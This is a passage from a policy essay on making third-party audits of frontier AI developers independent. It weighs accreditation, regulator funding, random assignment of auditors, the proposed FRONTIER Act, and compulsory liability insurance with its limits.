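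Sullivan answers the first objection by arguing that a credible market also protects careful auditors from competitors who undercut them. This is plausible, because an auditor that doesn't run tests can charge much less than one that does. Brundage and colleagues would lower the barrier to entry by letting people without accreditation do limited technical work. The objection about quality is harder to answer without inspections, so accreditation is best used to supplement them.

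### Taking the choice away from developers

The most direct remedy is for someone other than the developer to choose or pay the auditor. Brundage and colleagues list possible sources of money, including a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, and payments from businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. A 0.1% levy on the revenue of five developers, each with $5 billion a year, would raise $25 million a year, about a third of METR's reported funding commitments. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular funding model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. The Gujarat experiment is encouraging, but it tested several changes at once.

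Recent American proposals mostly stop short of this. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by the federal government. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that this would apply to roughly five companies. The bill text, in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), has several useful protections:

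- The verifier reports at least every six months, and sends each report to the government and the developer at the same time.
- It must describe any material limits on its access.
- Its lead assessor signs a statement that the report omits nothing material and that the organisation has no conflicts of interest.

The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that Congress's auditors would report every year on whether the verifiers were independent of the AI industry. Sending each verifier's report to the developer and the government at the same time would prevent the developer from softening it before the government saw it. But the developer would still pick the verifier, so a verifier could lose business by being strict.

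Fathom, which supports the bill, argues that competing verifiers would be "accountable for real-world outcomes". This works best when bad outcomes are common enough to expose bad verifiers. Suppose a lax verifier has five clients, each with an independent 1% chance of a catastrophe every year. There is a 78% chance that none of them has a catastrophe in five years, which would leave the verifier with a perfect record. During that time, it could win more clients by being cheap and easy to work with.

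Government appointment of auditors would remove the developer's choice but introduce political influence. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Trump administration officials had been sceptical of the groups best suited to reviewing advanced models, because of those groups' perceived ideological leanings and particularly their ties to effective altruism. If those officials had been appointing auditors, they might have excluded the most competent ones. Eastland describes the Accord as a change in this attitude, but a later administration could reverse it or favour other groups.

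Random selection largely answers this objection. The regulator could publish the qualifications, list everyone who meets them, and draw each developer's auditor by lot after removing those with conflicts. Neither the developer nor an official could then pick a friendly auditor, though officials could still try to influence who gets on the list. With only three or four qualified auditors, it would be easy to guess who might be drawn next. The draw would work better for routine tests, which more organisations can do, than for the most specialised investigations.

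Changing who appoints the auditor also won't help if the audit covers too little, even if the auditor is fully independent. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour much.

### Liability insurance

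AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance instead of verifiers chosen by developers. A verifier that approves a dangerous model may lose only its reputation, but an insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money, so it has a strong reason to pay for an accurate audit.

The Institute for Law & AI makes a related argument using fire insurance. A fire-resistant house protects the houses next to it, but its owner has little reason to pay for the neighbours' safety. An insurer that covers the whole street benefits from all the protection and can demand it. Similarly, an insurer that covers several AI developers would gain if one auditor's discovery helped them all fix the same weakness.

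Insurance has this effect only if the developer would otherwise have to pay for the harm. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, point out that California's main transparency law for large AI companies doesn't focus on making them liable for harm their systems cause. If a victim can't win a claim, the insurer loses nothing and has little reason to examine the model.

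The insurer also pays for losses only up to its policy limit. With a $1 billion limit, it pays the same amount for a $1 billion accident as for a $100 billion one, so it has no financial reason to spend more on preventing the larger one. Raising the limit may not be possible. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers lack data on how often AI systems cause losses and how large those losses are. Some are starting to exclude AI from their policies, and the private market can't absorb a catastrophe that hits many clients at once.

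CSIS proposes a national database of AI incidents to help insurers set prices, and a federal backstop for the largest losses, similar to the arrangement for nuclear accidents. The database would be useful with or without insurance, because investigators could match its incidents with auditors. The backstop would make cover easier to buy, but it would also shift the worst losses from insurers to taxpayers, removing much of the insurers' reason to pay for careful audits. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work better for ordinary risks from using AI systems than for the much less predictable risks of developing frontier models. A public body or an industry fund would probably still have to pay auditors to assess those development risks.
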